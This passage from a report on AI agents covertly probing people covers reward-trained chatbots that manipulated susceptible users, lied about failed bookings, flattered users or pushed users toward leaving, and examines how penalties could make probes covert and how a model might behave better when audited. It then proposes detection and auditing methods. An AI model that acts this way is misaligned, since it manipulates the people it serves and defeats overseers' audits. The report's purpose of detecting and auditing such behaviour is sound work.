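They also tried rewarding the teacher for how certain the second model was, whether or not it was right. This teacher did best with students who liked hands-on activities and worst with those who liked stories, whom it kept steering towards activities even after they had said what they preferred. Wan and colleagues think it was pushing every student to look like the same type. The car described earlier, which frightens every driver into braking, shows the same danger.

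A reward for accuracy avoids this problem, but the developer has to know the right answer. That is easy with a simulated student, whose preference the developer chose. With real people the developer often doesn't know the answer, and may be tempted to reward certainty instead.

### Rewarding approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users' approval. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users approved of being encouraged to give in and the rest approved of sound advice, the chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and treat everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in this chatbot.

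The chatbot didn't have to probe users to find the susceptible ones, because each user came with a background description. The descriptions of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that targeting of susceptible users also emerged when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

If a model had no clues about which users are susceptible to encouragement, rewarding it for approval would favor probing. Suppose encouragement earns 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 1 from anyone else, while sound advice earns 0 from both. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone loses an average of 0.96 points per user. Asking a question that reveals who is susceptible, and encouraging only those users, gains an average of 0.02 instead. The gain is small, but a question such as "Do you usually trust your own judgement?"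 would barely reduce the reward and sounds like ordinary concern.

Williams and colleagues chose settings in which bad behaviour would win approval, so their results show that this training can produce such behaviour but don't show how often it does. Later, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would mark a reply with a heart. In a live A/B test with real users, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts. The trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart as they leave, so the models had learned to end conversations, and the most strongly trained version sometimes said "bye" repeatedly for no reason.

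Some of the questions the chatbot dropped were courtesies such as "How can I help you further?", but training for approval can still discourage open probes as well as encourage manipulative ones. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues didn't report whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users in A/B tests liked it. Those tests measured much the same thing as the new reward, so they were unlikely to reveal a model that was too eager to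 please. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The episode shows that training on approval can go wrong in a widely used product, but it does not show that GPT-4o picked out susceptible individuals.

### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users are generally easier to deal with than real ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users used polite expressions such as "please" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 1% of messages from users simulated by GPT-4o were short, compared with 15% of messages from people, and that simulated users were less likely to make accusations. The paper calls this an "easy mode" for agents.

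The choice of simulated user affects what an assistant learns. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants that differed only in the simulated user they practised with, and asked 283 people to compare them. Practising with a language model told to act like a user made no measurable difference: people preferred that assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time. Practising with a model trained on real users' messages raised this to 58%. Even real messages are incomplete, because they don't record why someone closed the window.

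Annoyance is the easiest of the missing reactions to include in a reward. Sun and colleagues tried to include it with penalties for effort, and M R and colleagues with an impatient user. But both groups chose the numbers themselves. The formula for impatience also doesn't account for people who stop because they have said enough, which may be what happened in the study with real participants.

A reward can also account for privacy. Wang and colleagues reduced their assistant's reward for each sensitive fact a user disclosed. Without that penalty, total disclosure risk rose by more than half, from 0.058 to 0.092, while the benefit to users hardly changed. However, their simulated users refused every highly sensitive question, and the earlier experiment with data-collecting chatbots suggests that real people may not.

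Bystanders are harder to include because the conversation has only one simulated user. Developers could add a simulated seller to a negotiation and subtract the seller's losses from the reward, but they would have to decide whose losses count and how much.

The wish not to be studied is the hardest to build into a reward, partly because a simulated user can't object to a probe it doesn't recognise. Developers can penalise a model for asking again after a refusal, much as Sun and colleagues rewarded a model for leaving some users alone. But a firm rule would protect people better, for the reasons given earlier.

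### How a charge on questions could make probes covert

Suppose an assistant gains 0.30 points of reward from knowing a traveller's budget and loses 0.20 for each question it asks. Asking about the budget would then gain it 0.10 overall. The assistant could instead recommend a €900 hotel and see whether the traveller objects. This reveals the budget less precisely and might be worth only 0.20, but the assistant loses no points because it hasn't asked a question. Training would favour the fake recommendation, even though the traveller has to do just as much work and can no longer tell that it is a probe.

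The risk depends on what the penalty covers. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the assistant used a separate function to ask the user questions, and the penalties for effort applied to those questions. Such penalties could miss a false statement that prompts the user to correct it, like those made by the chatbot mentioned at the start.

None of these studies tested whether penalizing questions makes probes covert, but Williams and colleagues found something similar with lies. A chatbot that couldn't complete a booking learned to say that it had, because users disliked hearing about errors. The researchers then removed from the training data conversations that another model judged harmful. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking, but training still rewarded user approval, so it started talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

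A safer penalty would depend on what the model learns, however it probes. Developers know a simulated user's hidden facts, so they could reverse the curiosity reward. After each exchange, a second model would estimate the user's income, for example, and the assistant would lose points if the estimate had become more accurate. The assistant would then be penalized for what a fake hotel recommendation revealed about the user, just as it would for a question. The penalty would have to exempt information that users volunteer or that the task requires, and it would protect only the facts that developers thought to list.

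## How probing could be detected and audited

Limits and penalties on probing work only if someone can tell when an agent has probed. A video or transcript rarely shows whether an action was a covert probe. When a shop's AI assistant mentions that a rival sells the same sofa for less, it may be testing the customer or doing them a favour. An auditor therefore has to show why the agent chose the action. The evidence can come from the agent's own calculations, from what it does when it already has the answer, or from differences in what people receive.

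### Reading a planner's calculations

The operator of Sadigh and colleagues' planner could log the information term and the driving term separately for every manoeuvre. In the earlier worked example, with λ at 0.5, edging over scored 0.15 and waiting scored −0.04, so the car edged over. Without the information term, edging over would have scored −0.25 and waiting −0.05, so the car would have waited. Edging over was therefore a probe, because the information term changed the car's choice.

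The log has to include the manoeuvres the car rejected, so that an auditor can check whether the car would have made the same choice without the information term. For example, taking a motorway exit may be expected to reveal a lot about the driver behind, but the car would have taken its exit anyway. A log that held only the information gain of each chosen manoeuvre would make this look like a probe. The log should also record which hidden state each manoeuvre was expected to reveal, since a car may creep forward only to see past a parked van, not to test another driver.

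An auditor could check Hu and Fisac's planner for probing by setting to zero the number of steps in which it accounts for learning about the driver, since it has no information term to remove. This would remove any benefit from testing the driver but not the reason to keep a cautious gap, so a manoeuvre that disappears was probably a probe.

Bandit algorithms are easier to audit because the software can record the probability it gave each option and which option looked best at the time. If it shows someone the old checkout page when its data favour the new one, it is exploring.

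Researchers have run planners with and without information terms, but to compare how well the planners drive. Using the comparison to classify a car's individual actions is still a proposal, and it would require the operator to hand over the planner or complete logs.

### Supplying the answer

To check whether a language model is probing someone, an auditor can run the same situation twice and, only in the second run, tell the model what the person wants or will do. An action that the model takes only in the first run was probably a probe. This test is useful because a language model has no written objective that an auditor can read.

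Take the assistant that mentions a rival's price. The sofa costs €600, and the assistant may offer discounts. It says, truthfully, that another shop sells the sofa for €560. If the customer flinches, it offers a lower price, and if the customer shrugs, it doesn't. The auditor copies the conversation up to the moment before the remark, adds one line to the assistant's private instructions, and lets it continue. Because a model's replies vary, the auditor does this 200 times for each version. These invented results show how often two different assistants might mention the rival:

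| What the auditor adds | Assistant testing the customer | Assistant trying to help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| The customer's favourite colour is green | 58% | 61% |
| The customer would pay up to €650 | 5% | 20% |
| The customer would pay €550 at most | 25% | 90% |
| The shop will not change the €600 price | 8% | 62% |

With 200 runs per version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points. The line about the favourite colour is a control for the possibility that any extra sentence would have changed the assistant's behaviour.

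An auditor who tried only the €650 version would accuse both assistants of probing. The helpful one mentions the rival less often because it has learned that this customer isn't worried about money and has little use for the remark. The main source of false positives is that an action can depend on a fact without being an attempt to discover it. The last row distinguishes the two assistants because, if the price can't change, the shop gains nothing by learning the customer's limit, but the customer still benefits from hearing about a cheaper sofa.

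The stricter test described earlier, in which the agent expects to learn the answer soon, whatever it does, is less useful here because a helpful assistant could reasonably wait for the answer before deciding whether to mention the rival.

The test can also miss probes. The auditor has to guess which hidden fact the assistant is trying to learn, and telling it the customer's limit won't affect a remark meant to find out whether they are in a hurry. The assistant may distrust the fact it is given and check it anyway. It may recognise the audit and behave better than usual in every version of the test. Or it may mention rivals out of habit, because training rewarded the remark for what it revealed. That habit could persist even when the assistant has the answer, and the auditor would then have to examine the training reward instead.

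Moore and colleagues made the basic comparison in their persuasion experiment, but they counted open questions, not covert probes. Applying it to covert probes by a shop's assistant, with the extra versions in the table, is a proposal, and it requires access to the assistant's instructions. Without that access, a customer could type "I'd pay up to €650", but the assistant might treat that as bargaining.

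### What an agent has reason to find out

Before running any tests, an auditor can work out which facts an agent would benefit from knowing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect an agent's decision, the facts about its situation and the outcome that determines its score. The paper proves that the arrows alone are sometimes enough to show that a fact X has no value of information, meaning that knowing X couldn't improve the agent's score. The auditor adds an arrow from X to the decision, then checks whether X could still help predict the score once the decision and everything else the agent sees are known. If it couldn't, X has no value of information, whatever the probabilities are and however the score is calculated. For example, a customer's favourite singer has no bearing on whether they buy a sofa, so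 a shop's AI assistant has no sales reason to ask about it. If X could still help predict the score, the agent might benefit from knowing it, but whether it does depends on the probabilities and the scoring.

Supplying the hidden fact in a paired run amounts to adding that arrow, but the diagram shows what an ideal agent could gain, while the paired run shows what a particular model does. An agent may benefit from a fact without trying to discover it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) concluded that an earlier analysis, based partly on value of information, overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour.

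One of Everitt and colleagues' examples shows why auditors shouldn't look only for direct questions. A university predicts applicants' grades from their high school. In the example, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. Once the university knows the school, knowing an applicant's race would add nothing, so race has no value of information. But the best predictions still depend on race, through the school. If the university hides the school from its model, that dependence ends, but race becomes useful for prediction if the model can learn it. Similarly, a shop that forbids its assistant to ask about income should check whether the assistant is asking about holidays instead.

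The theory has a limitation that matters for probing. It covers a single decision, whereas a probe involves at least two, the probe itself and the later choice that uses the result. One way around this is to treat the later choice as a fixed rule. In the sofa example, the remark can then affect the shop's profit by two routes:

remark → recorded reaction → price → profit

remark → customer's opinion of the sofa's price → purchase → profit

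The first route is learning and the second is influence. Fixing the price blocks only the first, so the last row of the table helps separate the two.

Everitt and colleagues point out that their method can't measure how strong an incentive is, and that it requires the user to know what causes what. Their results are proofs with illustrative examples, not audits of working products.

### Comparing what people receive

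Outsiders usually can't rerun a company's software, but they can compare what it sends to different accounts. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) describes AdFisher, a tool that runs two groups of automated browsers, has them behave differently, and compares the ads each group gets. In one experiment, only the browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse received ads for Watershed Rehab, a rehabilitation centre.

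That result shows that the ads were targeted based on browsing history. In a random experiment, similar accounts would receive different things. The Instacart investigation looked for both targeting and random experiments. In most of its tests, volunteers selected in-store pickup so that delivery costs couldn't affect the prices.

The pattern of prices also suggests that software had sorted the shoppers into groups. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all the shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. If ten items had each varied independently between two prices, there would have been 1,024 possible price combinations, and few shoppers would have seen the same one. Instacart said it made its random assignments by product category and location.

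But Groundwork Collaborative and its partners couldn't tell from the prices who was running the test, and found out only by asking the companies. Target told them that it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't dictate its prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how much to add. In earlier research that WIRED (2014) reported, investigators found price differences on some websites, including Sears's, but never discovered the cause.

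Readers can also infer too much from such findings. The International Center for Law & Economics objected that coverage of the Instacart study conflated the claims that prices vary, that algorithms set them, that the algorithms use personal data, and that consumers suffer. The study supported the claim that prices vary, but not the claim that the algorithms use personal data.

Recruiting people is laborious, and most of the Instacart volunteers didn't send in usable records. Some didn't want to create an account, and others photographed the wrong size of cereal box. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, instead used a browser extension that recorded the ads paid participants saw for a week, then swapped the ads in the second week to study the effect on the participants. The second week was itself an experiment on the participants, who had signed up for it.

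Chatbots and programming agents are harder to compare because their replies vary even when nobody is running a test. An auditor could send the same request many times from each of several accounts. Suppose a programming tool gives short plans 20% of the time in one arm of an A/B test and 60% of the time in the other. Over 50 requests, each account in the first arm would get about 10 short plans and each account in the second about 30, typically varying by about three. Twenty accounts would form two obvious clusters. The user who discovered the Claude Code test did so without such a systematic method, but one person might never notice a subtler change.

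### Experiments left in plain sight

The largest count of live experiments in this report came from reading websites' code. For *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild*, Reisman used Princeton University's web crawler to visit the home pages of the 100,000 most popular websites in January 2016. Some of them ran their A/B tests through Optimizely, a company whose software sent the full test plan to every visitor's browser. Anyone who knew where to look could see how a site grouped its visitors and which versions it was testing.

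Reisman found about 51,471 experiments on 3,306 websites, with an average of 2.4 versions each. At least 17 news sites had tested headlines. Some New York Times readers saw that Turkey's prime minister had quit "in Rift With President", while others may have seen a headline about the country's "Authoritarian Turn". Two charities had tested different default donation amounts. A fitness company had singled out visitors from six internet addresses, labelled as spending more than $1,000, and tested whether to show them a "learn more" or "buy now" button.

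Visitors generally could not know about the tests unless they read the code. The New York Times's privacy policy, for example, did not indicate that the newspaper might test headlines. Reisman's team released a browser extension that pointed out possible experiments on a page.

The total is only a rough guide to the amount of probing. Some of the "experiments" were repairs, such as a fix for a broken sign-in link, because developers found Optimizely convenient for changing pages. But the crawler visited only home pages, and the count covered only one company's customers. The labels are better evidence of purpose than price comparisons because the website's own staff wrote them.

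What this kind of audit can detect depends on how a company builds its tests. If its servers choose the version before sending the page, the browser receives only the chosen version. Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, consider tests of underlying algorithms especially opaque for this reason. They still expect outside monitoring to give users some power, and cite a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues in support.

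### What a record would hold

Auditors would have much less to reconstruct if operators recorded their probes. Polonioli and colleagues propose a short "A/B Test Card" with 15 questions covering the hypothesis, whether another method would do, consent, deception, vulnerable people, the timetable and the plan for stopping. One question is whether extending the test would raise new concerns. For example, a test that changes how much political news people see might matter more as an election approaches.

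The card is a proposal, and its authors designed it for experiments that people plan. A record for an agent's probes could be similar. For the sofa assistant, it might read:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out which customers will pay the full €600 |
| Probe | Mention a rival's price of €560 |
| People affected | Up to 2,000 customers in March |
| Expected harm | 300 customers pay more than they would have without the probe |
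| Stopping rule | Stop on 31 March, or after 20 complaints |
| Use of the data | Set the price in the same conversation, then delete after 90 days |
| Actual harm | 410 customers paid more, by an average of €32 |

The operator should complete every entry except the last before the test begins. Otherwise it could choose a respectable purpose after seeing the results. Comparing expected with actual harm is most useful across many records. One underestimate may be bad luck, but a long run of them means the operator should correct its estimates.

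If an agent invents its own probes, its operator can't fill out a separate form for each one. The operator could instead record the rule that generates them and have the software log each use and how many people it affected. The stated purpose may still be false. If the shop writes that the remark "helps customers compare prices", an auditor can check this with the fixed-price run.

### Who could inspect it

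A good record is of little use if only the operator can see it. Different inspectors would learn different things:

| Form of inspection | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Purpose and risks, before the probe affects anyone | Tests that staff don't submit, and risks the company prefers to overlook |
| Public register | Patterns across companies, and tests that failed | Whether the stated purpose is true |
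| Regulator's access | Code, logs and harm to individuals | Anything the regulator doesn't ask for |
| Court disclosure | Internal messages about the real purpose | Tests that nobody has sued over |

Of these, only internal review normally happens early enough to stop a bad test. Polonioli and colleagues note that Microsoft and Meta have set up review boards, but doubt how independent such boards can be. They propose adding outside members and publishing reviews, at least on request. To avoid delays, they would let the internal members approve a test alone if those members all agreed and the outside members took too long. That exception could undermine outside oversight, because a company would have little reason to help the outside members decide quickly. Outside experts may also not be well prepared. Polonioli and colleagues cite a study in which only 6% of research review boards had adequate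 tools for judging internet research.

A public register could spoil the tests it lists. McKinley, a programmer, argues against announcing the details of active experiments because motivated users can overturn the result more easily than companies expect. An operator could avoid this by publishing the record after the test. To prove that it hadn't changed the record in the meantime, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the record at the start. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. People in the test would learn about it too late to refuse, but the record may help them decide whether to keep using the service.

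Regulators can demand information that companies would not publish, but only if they choose to. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies to hand over information about pricing based on personal data. In its preliminary report, the agency found that companies supplying pricing tools could set prices using detailed information about individuals. According to Groundwork Collaborative, the Trump administration then shelved the investigation.

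Lawsuits can uncover the most candid evidence, but usually long after the test, and a court may seal it, as happened with the TikTok document on its holdout group.

McKinley also objects that disclosure takes work. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that large companies run tens of thousands of A/B tests a year. If a company ran 20,000 and a five-person board spent an hour on each, the reviews would take 100,000 hours, the work of about 56 full-time staff. Reviewing only the riskiest 2% would take 2,000 hours, roughly one person's job. Software could fill in much of the record for the rest, since it already has to store the versions, dates and group sizes. Choosing the 2% would be difficult, because staff who want to avoid a review have a reason to call their test low-risk.

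Companies also have a legitimate interest in hiding unfinished products from competitors. Publishing tests after a delay would protect most of these products, and a regulator could inspect sensitive tests in confidence. Thousands of websites were already sending their test plans to every visitor, including competitors, through Optimizely scripts. This suggests that companies sometimes overstate the danger of disclosure, though some of the websites' owners may not have realised what they were sharing.

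Privacy is harder to reconcile with auditing. A full log of the sofa assistant's probes would include each customer's reaction and an estimate of what they would pay, which customers might not want anyone to keep. The public register could be limited to totals, while a regulator could see individual records for a limited time. But deleting records early destroys evidence. TikTok's staff could review what the boy in the holdout group had seen only because the company still had a record of it a year later.
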